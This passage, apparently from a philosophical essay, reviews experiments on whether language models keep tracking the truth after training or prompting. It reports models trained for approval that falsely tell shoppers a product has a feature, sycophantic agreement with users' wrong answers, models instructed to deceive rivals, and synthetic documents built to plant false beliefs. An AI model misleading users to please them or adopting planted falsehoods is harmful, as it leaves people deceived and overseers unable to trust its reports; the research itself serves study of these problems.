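Some researchers have trained models on rewards or texts that favour false answers, much like the raters who think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Most then checked whether the network still contained information about the truth, or whether that information still affected its outputs. Neither result proves that a state kept its function, but both can rule out some of the four possible outcomes: the state keeps its old function, keeps it as a means, becomes a vestige or gets a new function.

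### Selling to shoppers who cannot check

Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for approval makes language models indifferent in this way. They simulated 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the shopper wants a certain feature but sees only prices, while an assistant sees some or all of the products' features. In the three versions of each scenario, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or did not mention the feature. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with copies trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. In the remaining cases, the assistant said it didn't know.

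| The cheapest product | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed it, after | Denied it, before | Denied it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Before this training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that the product had than one it lacked. Afterwards the difference was 30 points, so the facts still influenced what the assistant said, but much less. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

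To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts or had merely stopped reporting them, Liang and colleagues also asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature. They treated the probability of the first token of its answer as its belief, *p*, and compared this with its explicit claim, *y*, which is 1 if it says that the product has the feature and 0 if it says that it doesn't. Their Bullshit Index is

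$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose that half of a model's beliefs are 0.9 and half are 0.1, and that it claims a feature only when its belief is 0.9. The correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If training leaves the beliefs alone but makes the model also claim 68 percent of the features to which it gives a probability of 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.44 and the index rises to 0.56.

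The index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). This alone doesn't show that the model's beliefs stayed accurate, because the index would also rise if training had scrambled the beliefs and left the claims unchanged. Better evidence is that claims increased most where the model's own multiple-choice answers gave the feature a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

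If they are right, training did not replace the state that carries information about the feature. The state still affects the multiple-choice answers and, to some extent, the sales talk, so it isn't a complete vestige. But this training probably did not maintain it. A shopper who cannot check the features will be pleased to hear that the cheapest product has the right one, so an assistant could earn approval by always saying yes. It would not need information about which features the product has, unlike a model that has to predict which mistake its raters will make. The state may have survived only because other uses maintained it during pretraining and this stage then did not change it.

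The experiment has two other limitations. It records the trained model's multiple-choice answers but doesn't measure its activations. The facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can still read a list of features after training for approval, but it doesn't test whether the model's stored knowledge survives.

### Where agreement with the user arises

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite Perez and colleagues' 2023 finding that sycophancy grows with model size, and Sharma and colleagues' finding that the preference data used in training favours agreement. Later experiments have made it harder to accept the simple explanation these findings suggest, that pretraining gives a model's states the function of tracking the truth and raters then give them the function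 of tracking what users want to hear.

Wang and colleagues gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice exam questions together with a user's wrong opinion. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time. The models would have chosen some of these answers without the opinion, so the figure overstates how often they gave up a correct one. The seven included Pythia and OPT, which never went through preference optimization, so a model evidently does not need that training to follow a user's opinion.

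Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed this behaviour through the stages of training. They took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and measured how often it switched to a wrong option when the prompt hinted at that option. Some hints were opinions such as "I think the answer is B", while others were irrelevant facts or made-up earlier answers. They traced the switches to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In three models, resetting eight heads (Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024) to the activity they had without the hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. The mechanism that produces the correct answer was therefore still intact, and the model used it again once the hint stopped interfering.

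These heads already existed in the base models. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a post-trained model, the post-trained model switched about as often as before. Most base models also followed hints in plain text, and post-training reduced switching in that format in four of six model families. It increased switching in OLMo 2 from 33 to 43 percent, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text the model wrote instead of the probabilities it gave each letter.

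Post-training did make a large difference in chat format, where base models rarely answer correctly. After training on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies, Llama's base model switched to the hinted answer as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lightly trained models answered only about half of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73 percent for the other model. But none of the 200 or so examples contained a hint, so this training could not reward agreement with one and cannot have selected the heads for that effect. On a selected-effects theory, agreement is a by-product, just as the thumping of a heart is a by-product of pumping blood.

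Even more surprisingly, the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made false hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons between the models before and after it. Eleven of the increases were statistically significant. The comparisons covered Tülu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at three. The exception was the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3, whose weights changed very little in this stage. Perhaps the training strengthened attention to the prompt because the prompt usually contains the numbers and instructions needed for a correct answer, and attention to hints increased too, again as a by-product.

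To test whether changes in attention explain the increase, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage. In the smaller Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, this moved each version 61 to 73 percent of the way towards the other's response to opinions. Some control layers in Tülu 3 had a similar effect, so the Tülu 3 result failed a criterion they had set in advance. They then excluded the layer that seemed to be responsible and tested 20 new random sets of layers in each model, which had much weaker effects.

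### Fetching an answer and registering an error

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the attention heads that carry a user's opinion from those that fetch an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion reaches the last token of the prompt from about layer 12, but the model does not settle on an answer until layer 17. On questions where a false opinion had always changed the model's answer, resetting the four most important opinion heads cut agreement from 100 to 13.5 percent.

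They then compared the base and post-trained models. On a scale where 1 means that patching a head fully restores the original answer, the ten strongest answer-fetching heads had an average effect of 0.118 in the base model and 0.117 in the post-trained model. The effect of the strongest opinion heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. This looks as if a truth-tracking mechanism survived post-training while another mechanism began to override it. But probes found the correct answer in the answer-fetching heads when the user gave no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when the user gave one. If these heads have the function of fetching true answers, the opinion makes them misrepresent. They may be working correctly, though, if their function is to fetch the answer most likely to come next, since people often repeat an answer that someone has just given.

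A different group of heads became active when the user only asked whether the model was sure, without offering an alternative. Several of them carried the model's original correct answer and appeared to suppress it. This resembles a network using the truth to produce an untrue reply. However, the model had already written its first answer in the conversation, so the heads may have tracked that answer because it was the one to withdraw, not because it was true.

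In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked instead for a signal that a statement is false. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users' correct and incorrect opinions. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Removing the shared heads from a small Gemma model raised its agreement with false opinions from 28 to 81 percent, so these heads normally helped the model resist them. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent, so other parts of the network must also be able to tell true from false.

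This seems to conflict with a finding by Wang and colleagues. They converted each layer's activations directly into answer probabilities, and found that when a user stated a wrong opinion, no layer showed a strong preference for the correct answer. But a network can represent that Sydney isn't Australia's capital without yet favouring Canberra. Chen and colleagues point out that converting activations this way misses information that isn't yet in a form the network can output.

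Pandey also examined whether the signal survived changes in post-training:

| Models compared | Agreement with false opinions | What happened to the shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, which added preference optimization | Rose 3.6-fold | The heads' importance for the two tasks remained just as closely correlated (0.846 before, 0.848 after) |
| Llama 70B, versions 3.1 and 3.3 | Fell from 39% to 3.5% | 57 of the top 72 heads shared before, 51 after |
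| Mistral 7B Instruct, trained not to agree | Fell from 28% to 2% | A probe trained on one task worked about as well on the other as before |
| Gemma 2B, trained not to agree | Fell from 52% to 28% | The same |

The last two comparisons have the best controls. Pandey trained one copy of each model on 1,000 pairs of answers and another on neutral pairs. The probes' scores changed by less than 0.026, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But these two experiments rewarded models for resisting falsehoods, which should preserve a signal that detects them. Zephyr is the only model in which the signal survived while agreement with false opinions increased, and the only evidence that it survived is that the same heads remained important for both tasks.

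Finding a signal in the network also does not show that the model uses it at that point. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, identified sycophantic outputs from the middle layers of a Gemma 3 model with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), probes perfectly distinguished different kinds of sycophancy at layer 18, but removing the relevant activations there had little effect. The same intervention was about 80 times as disruptive a few layers later.

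### A mistake for Bob and the truth for Alice

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight models on each set, producing 96 models. Training rewarded the true answer when a prompt named Alice, and the answer given by a false but consistent rule when it named Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

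They trained probes on the activations for Alice's prompts and then tested them on Bob's. A probe could score well on Alice's prompts by detecting either the truth or what the model was about to say, but these differ on Bob's prompts. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still detected the truth. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's false output, as we would expect if the network works out the correct answer first and then applies Bob's rule.

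Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the truth a probe recovered as

$$\frac{\text{probe's score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob, it scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Most of these models were trained through a small set of added parameters. Updating all the weights lowered the best method's recovery on hard questions only from 76 to 69 percent, so the limits on what training could change were not the only reason information about the truth survived.

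The 12 false rules also partly test whether a model retains the truth only when it needs it to produce Bob's answers. A model has to know the correct sum to answer Bob's addition questions. But in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the model could ignore the relation between the sentences and still get full reward. The best method recovered 86 percent of the gap on this task and 81 percent on addition, so the truth was still there even when Bob's answers did not require it.

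One set of questions, nearly the same as the Canberra case, asks whether Bob thinks a city is the capital of a region, and Bob always chooses the most populous city. The models had trouble learning this mistake. Their floor was 0.89 and their ceiling 0.93, which leaves almost no gap to recover, so the set provides little evidence about what would happen to a state that tracks capitals.

The experiment's main weakness for our purposes is that the same fine-tuning rewarded the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, so it could have maintained every state that tracked the truth. Under nearly all theories of function, these states could then keep their old content, even on Bob's prompts. The experiment does show that training a model to give false answers in some contexts doesn't force it to erase the states that track the truth. Researchers would have to train models on Bob's answers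 alone to find out whether these states survive without any reward for correct answers.

### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to this by training models on a false claim without rewarding the true one anywhere. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text. The success condition was therefore the same as in pretraining, but in the new documents cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

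Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, and tested whether the model used them in other tasks. The model trained on the cake documents applied the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and considered it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Most planted facts also persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, and when another model argued with it for four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, making the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on six planted facts.

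By these tests, the false facts had taken over much of the true ones' role, but the true facts had not always disappeared. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. In one response about cakes, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice but settled on 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on 200 unrelated questions and applied it to the models' internal representations of the planted facts. Except for the most absurd ones, the probe mostly classified the planted fact as true and the original as false. This is weaker evidence of replacement than it seems, because a persuasive prompt, which changes no weights, had the same effect. The prompt did not produce lasting belief either, since models that had only received a prompt often gave up the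 false fact under pressure. The probe evidently detects what the model treats as true in a particular context, which may not be everything it has stored.

They therefore tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model and added 20 topics with no planted facts. They looked for a direction that separated true from false across 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The planted true facts made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognizing artificial training documents.

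| Kind of false fact | Example | Earlier training | Could the strict probe tell that it was false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Nothing to contradict it | No |
| Event within the period its training data covers | A golfer turned down a new league | Some reports contradict it | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Conflicts with general knowledge | Yes |
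| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science | Yes |

The planted facts were hardest to detect where the pretraining text contradicted them least. The first row is therefore poor evidence of replacement, because the model had no earlier record of those events to replace. The clearest candidates for replacement are three facts in the second row that contradicted something in the pretraining text but that a linear probe could not distinguish from true facts after they were planted. Even for these, the probe's failure does not prove that the original fact was completely erased.

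Where the probe succeeded, the model may have kept some trace of the fact being false. But Slocum and colleagues warn that the probe might have responded to something else. The documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one feature the probe relied on seemed to detect how normal a text was.

Even if a false fact fully replaces a true one, the state that stores it may keep the same function. Someone who learns from a forged cookbook that cakes bake at 450°F has a false memory of how to bake cakes, not a correct memory of what the cookbook says. Similarly, the network might still use the same state to represent baking temperatures, and that state would now be wrong. The standard probe's results support this reading, because it learned from unrelated questions and still grouped planted facts with ordinary truths. Training seems to have changed what the network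 treats as true without replacing its general way of distinguishing truth from falsehood.

As in the Canberra case, theories of function disagree about whether the new temperature is an error. On undated theories, it is. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, if only the final stage is recent, the state's function comes from whatever made it useful in predicting the new documents, and 450°F matched them perfectly. Replacing a stored fact is therefore different from replacing a function, and these experiments provide much better evidence that the fact was replaced.

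### Training a model to sound incapable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, instilled beliefs in language models without stating them. They fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves. Three beliefs were negative, such as being incapable, and three were their positive counterparts. The set for each belief had about 343 reactions, at most 1.2 percent of which used a word that named the belief.

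The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six replies, one for each belief. They counted only the 60 items that required a kind of response absent from the training, such as an explanation of an event. On these, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect. Across three models with three training runs each, the version trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral version did in every comparison.

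Training on these reactions also affected whether models gave factual answers. Wu and colleagues compared the "incapable" and "capable" versions in five sets of trained models. Both versions got about the same number right when they had to choose an answer. When they could also answer "I don't know", the incapable version did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly. The new training had preserved the states needed for the right answers but changed how readily the models used them. This matches the pattern in the simulated shop, although these models became too reluctant to make claims instead of too eager.

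This study is weaker evidence about whether a new belief can replace an old one. Before training, no belief about the self dominated the models' choices, and the most common one often changed with the instructions in the prompt. The training may therefore have added a belief where the models had no settled one. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, the researchers also did not test whether contrary evidence would dislodge the new beliefs.

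### What a quick return shows

If the truth-tracking processing survives training that rewards falsehoods, a little more training might bring the old answers back. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they could control. They found that fine-tuning usually leaves an old ability in place and adds a little processing on top, which they call a wrapper. When they trained the models further on tasks that required the ability, it came back after a few updates. This agrees with the experiments on toxic language in GPT-2, where changing a few weights restored the old behaviour.

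*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) proposes a general reason why later training is easy to undo. Ji and colleagues measure how well a model can compress the texts from each training stage, and argue that the more data a stage has, the less further training changes the compression of its texts. If the change were exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, further training would affect OLMo 2's compression of its supervised fine-tuning data more than 6,000 times as much as its compression of the far larger pretraining text. The effect became stronger with larger models and more pretraining data, but Ji and colleagues did not test it systematically through a full course of pretraining and post-training.

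A model that drifts back towards its pretraining data won't necessarily return to the truth, because likely text includes common mistakes. If "Sydney" was the most likely answer in that data for the capital of Australia, and reinforcement learning had taught the model to say "Canberra", the model would drift back to the false answer.

A fast return suggests that training had not thoroughly replaced the old processing, since the network would otherwise have had to learn it again. But it doesn't show whether the old state had kept its function or was only a vestige. Unused weights decay so slowly in post-training that the model could start using an idle state again as quickly as one it had used all along.

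Retraining also changes what it is supposed to test, because under both Schwartz's and Godfrey-Smith's theories it can restore an idle state's function. None of these experiments damaged a state during the earlier stage to see whether the original training would repair it.

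## Experiments in which only the context changes

Researchers have written prompts that rearrange a network's representations of ordinary words, and others that reverse a truth direction. A theory of content must specify whether the network's states then represent something new. If only changes to the weights can create functions, these prompts would seem unable to change what the states are about, because they leave the weights unchanged.

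### Familiar words on a new map

In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave Llama 3.1 8B only the list of words they visited, in order, up to 1,400 words long. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

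Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word over its recent appearances and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. As the list grew, the points formed a slightly uneven grid, with neighbouring words close together. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were near each other in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in a late layer, matching their positions on the ring.

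To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average activation vector for word *i*. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, and the model needed more context to begin that climb on larger grids. Smaller Llama and Gemma models showed the same order of events.

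Language models normally represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues used a prompt that placed the days on a ring in a scrambled order. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order. The calendar ring remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. The prompt therefore added a structure without erasing the one from pretraining, so both stages could contribute content to the same activations.

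### A map or a trace of the previous word

The new arrangement might be a by-product of a simpler process. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 post that reproduces the grid experiment, attributes the model's success to two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the list. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so repeating an earlier pair gives a valid step.

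With all its heads working, the model put about 90 percent of its probability on valid words. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 40 percent, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30 percent. Removing 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85 percent. The grid broke up without the previous-token heads but remained visible without the induction heads, even though the model could no longer use the list well.

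The post also shows that a grid can emerge from random vectors. Give each word a random vector *e<sub>i</sub>* and add the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

*N(i)* is the set of neighbours of word *i*. Plotting the new vectors reveals the grid, because the vectors of neighbouring words are now built partly from the same vectors. Previous-token heads do something similar, since the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. On this account, a single activation represents a word and the word before it, and the grid appears when researchers average many activations.

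Park and colleagues found some evidence that the model uses the arrangement. When they moved the activations for one word to another word's position on the plot, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when they changed nothing. But this result fits both explanations, because moving "apple" to the position of "math" may make later heads treat it as "math" and look up what followed "math" earlier in the list.

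Copying may not be the whole mechanism either. Previous-token heads work from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only late in the list, and the post doesn't explain why. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a test designed to separate learning from memorization, using contexts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. It concludes that the model also uses a learned representation of the graph.

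Even if the model has learned a map, it can make little use of it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rearrangement in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models continued a walk well when it was part of their own reply, but badly when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it after a short interruption. The arrangement was at least as clear in the second case, so a poorer map doesn't explain the failure.

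Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule after the walk, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. On a four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 percent right. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some got more than 75 percent right, so those models could learn the rule itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on grids.

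These failures affect what the states can represent, because Coelho Mollo and Millière require some part of the system to use a state for the information it carries. If later processing uses only the trace of the previous word, the state represents which word came before, and the network does not represent the grid, even though researchers can calculate it from the activations.

### A truth direction that reverses

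The grid experiment used meaningless lists, but ordinary conversation can also change internal states. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". From general questions, they found a direction that separated factual answers from false ones. They then tested the direction after various conversations, using the score

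$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right)$$

where *φ* is how strongly the activations point towards "factual", *a<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>* is the factual answer to question *q<sub>i</sub>*, and *a<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>* is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores change places, it subtracts 3.

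Lampinen and colleagues first used a prompt in which a user announced that it was "opposite day", followed by two wrong answers as examples. The margin turned negative, meaning that the direction now marked false answers as factual. The direction may only ever have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a second one on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelled by the real facts.

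This more robust direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. On questions about the topic of each conversation, the margin went from positive to negative, while on general questions it stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

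| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the one about whether a model has experiences, because counting "no" as the factual answer to that question takes a side in a philosophical dispute.

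For these conversations, the researchers replayed scripts as if Gemma had written them, but a live conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. The 12-billion-weight Gemma changed somewhat less than the largest one, and the 4-billion-weight version hardly changed. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the researchers to test it on the longer conversations.

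Lampinen and colleagues think the model's states adjust to the role it is playing. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the direction swung back and forth as each side spoke. When the model had only written a story about a civilization inside the sun, the direction barely moved. After the chakras conversation, having the model criticize its earlier replies in one more exchange moved the direction much of the way back. If the model had lastingly changed what it took to be true, the direction probably wouldn't have followed the speaker so closely.

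### What a reversed probe measures

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found smaller effects when they instructed Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false claims the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For all 15 characters, the prompt lowered the scores of the accepted claims less than those of the rejected ones. But the accepted claims still did not score as true, and Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to role-play changes its words much more than its representation of truth.

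Some of the disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues may come from differences in the models and probes, and some from what the model had already said. In the chakras conversation, the model had spent several turns asserting the kind of claim the researchers tested, whereas the Darwin prompt described a man and his period. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found little change on topics the conversation had not covered.

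*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with any reversed probe. In its game, the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. As in the experiment with Alice and Bob, a probe fitted only on the truthful cases could be detecting either the truth or the required answer. The two are always opposites when the model answers a rival, so a probe that detects the required answer will rank true and false in reverse.

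In one experiment, a prompt instructed Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on allies scored 0.015 with rivals, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.0 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the true number. Jayabahu notes that the second probe had about twice as many examples, that it may have read a stored copy of the prompt, and that the result does not show that the model used the information.

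Changing the probe can also be mistaken for a change in the model. Jayabahu varied the wording of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B in 14 ways. A new probe fitted for each wording scored from 0.08 to 1.0 with rivals, while a probe fitted only once scored at least 0.875 on every wording.

Lampinen and colleagues had partly dealt with this problem by including opposite day when they fitted their direction, so it could not simply have been tracking the answer that the instructions required. But opposite day is a game in which everyone knows the real answers, so a direction that tracked what the current speaker sincerely accepts would fit those examples as well as one that tracked the truth. Such a direction would also reverse when the speaker became a believer in chakras.

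### New content, a new vehicle or a fiction

Suppose a model that normally names Canberra as the capital of Australia plays a tour guide who thinks the capital is Sydney. During the conversation, the model's truth direction comes to mark "Sydney is the capital" as true. The direction's content might have changed, so that it now indicates what the guide would say. Or a different direction might now carry the old content and mark which statements are true. The model might also be representing a fiction, with the direction still marking what holds in the situation under discussion, which in ordinary conversation is the real world. The direction's content would then follow a constant rule, much as the word "today" picks out a different date each day without changing its meaning.

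There is also a simpler possibility. The direction may still mark what is true, and the conversation may have led the model into error.

To separate these cases, researchers could first fit a new probe on ordinary conversations and many kinds of role-play, always labelling statements by the real facts. If a direction found this way still favours Canberra during the guide's conversation, they would know that the information survives, but not yet which parts of the model use it. They could then change the old direction during the role-play and see whether the guide's answer changes. Finally, they could end the role-play and ask the model to address a letter to the Australian parliament, which requires knowing what city the parliament is in.

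| Explanation | Effect of changing the old direction during the role-play | What guides the letter |
|---|---|---|
| New content | Differs from its effect in ordinary conversation | The old direction, if its original use returns |
| New vehicle | Little or none | A new direction, which favours Canberra |
| Represented fiction | The same as in ordinary conversation | The old direction, which favours Canberra again |
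| Error | The same as in ordinary conversation | The old direction, which still favours Sydney |

Nobody has run this whole experiment, though Lampinen and colleagues tried something like the middle step. With no earlier conversation, pushing the model's activations along a certain direction made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often. This suggests that later processing had begun to use the direction differently, as it would if the content had changed. In the consciousness conversation, however, the push still made "yes" more frequent. They also had to use a different direction for this test, taken from just before the answer, so the result does not settle what happened to the factuality direction.

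The fiction explanation fits that direction best so far. It accounts for the swings during the debate and the partial recovery after the model criticized itself. It also explains why a story had little effect, since the questions came after the story had ended. An error would probably have lasted longer, and a new vehicle would not explain why the old direction follows the speaker so closely.

On a theory based on selection, whether an activation counts as an error also depends on why training kept the direction. Marking the guide's mistake as true is a success if pretraining kept the direction because it helped predict what each writer would accept, but an error if post-training kept it because it marked the real facts.

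### Selection during a single conversation

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some selection can also happen during prompting. Pretraining text contains so many kinds of task that a model learns to pick up new ones from examples. A prompt might pair colour words with amounts of red, green and blue, such as "cyan" with 0, 100 and 100, and then ask for another colour. Success depends on the colours themselves, not only on the words. They propose that the model forms an internal objective for the task and optimizes it while processing the prompt, and that this optimization selects activations that help the model succeed.

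They base this on work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that transformers can carry out gradient descent without changing their weights. The simplest case is fitting a straight line. Suppose that a prompt gives inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* with outputs *y<sub>i</sub>*, and that a program starts with a slope of zero and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared error. Its prediction for a new input *x* is

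$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where *η* is the size of the step. An attention head also adds up stored values, giving each a weight that depends on how well its key matches the current query. If the head leaves out the usual rescaling of these weights, it can compute exactly this sum. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The head has continued the doubling pattern although no weight in the network has changed.

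This work showed that attention could imitate gradient descent and that networks trained on simple prediction tasks learned to do so. Whether large language models learn tasks from a prompt in the same way is less clear. Park and colleagues interpreted the falling energy in their grid experiment as a sign of a hidden optimization process, but the induction-circuit explanation doesn't require one. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B learns from examples in a prompt. The model first carries information from earlier examples into later ones, then combines them to make its prediction. The identified paths accounted for at least 90 percent of its performance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that other heads help induction heads adapt by bringing in information from further back. These studies describe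 retrieving and combining information, which may sometimes have the same result as optimization, but they give no direct evidence of gradient descent.

Even real gradient descent within a prompt might not be selection of the kind that creates functions. During training, changes to the weights depend on their results and then persist. In the straight-line example, the head calculates a good prediction in one step, so no earlier state has lasted because it succeeded. A calculation spread over many layers comes closer to selection if each layer corrects errors left by the one before. That might count as feedback under Shea's theory, but Garson's would still require states that compete to persist.

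A long conversation is a better candidate. A model might try several kinds of answer, have most of them rejected, and continue with the kind the user accepted. The activations from the rejected answers also stay in the context, so the answers compete for influence on later processing rather than for survival. The user's reaction changes how much influence each has.

If such competition did create functions, modern-history theories would have an awkward implication. The most recent selection would always be in the current conversation, so a few hundred words from a user could outweigh trillions of tokens of training. A theory that counted selection within the conversation would need to explain why it doesn't erase the functions established by earlier training.

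### Functions that training passes on

Millikan's derived functions explain how adaptation can happen during a conversation without selection taking place in it. For a chameleon, evolution supplies the general function of hiding the animal, and the rock it is sitting on determines what a particular skin pattern has to match.

A language model's training could work in the same way. Pretraining favoured attention heads that pick up regularities in the text at hand, because such heads improved predictions on many kinds of text. When these heads process a new list of words, the states they produce have the function of matching the regularities in that list. The function still comes from training, but the prompt supplies the particular content.

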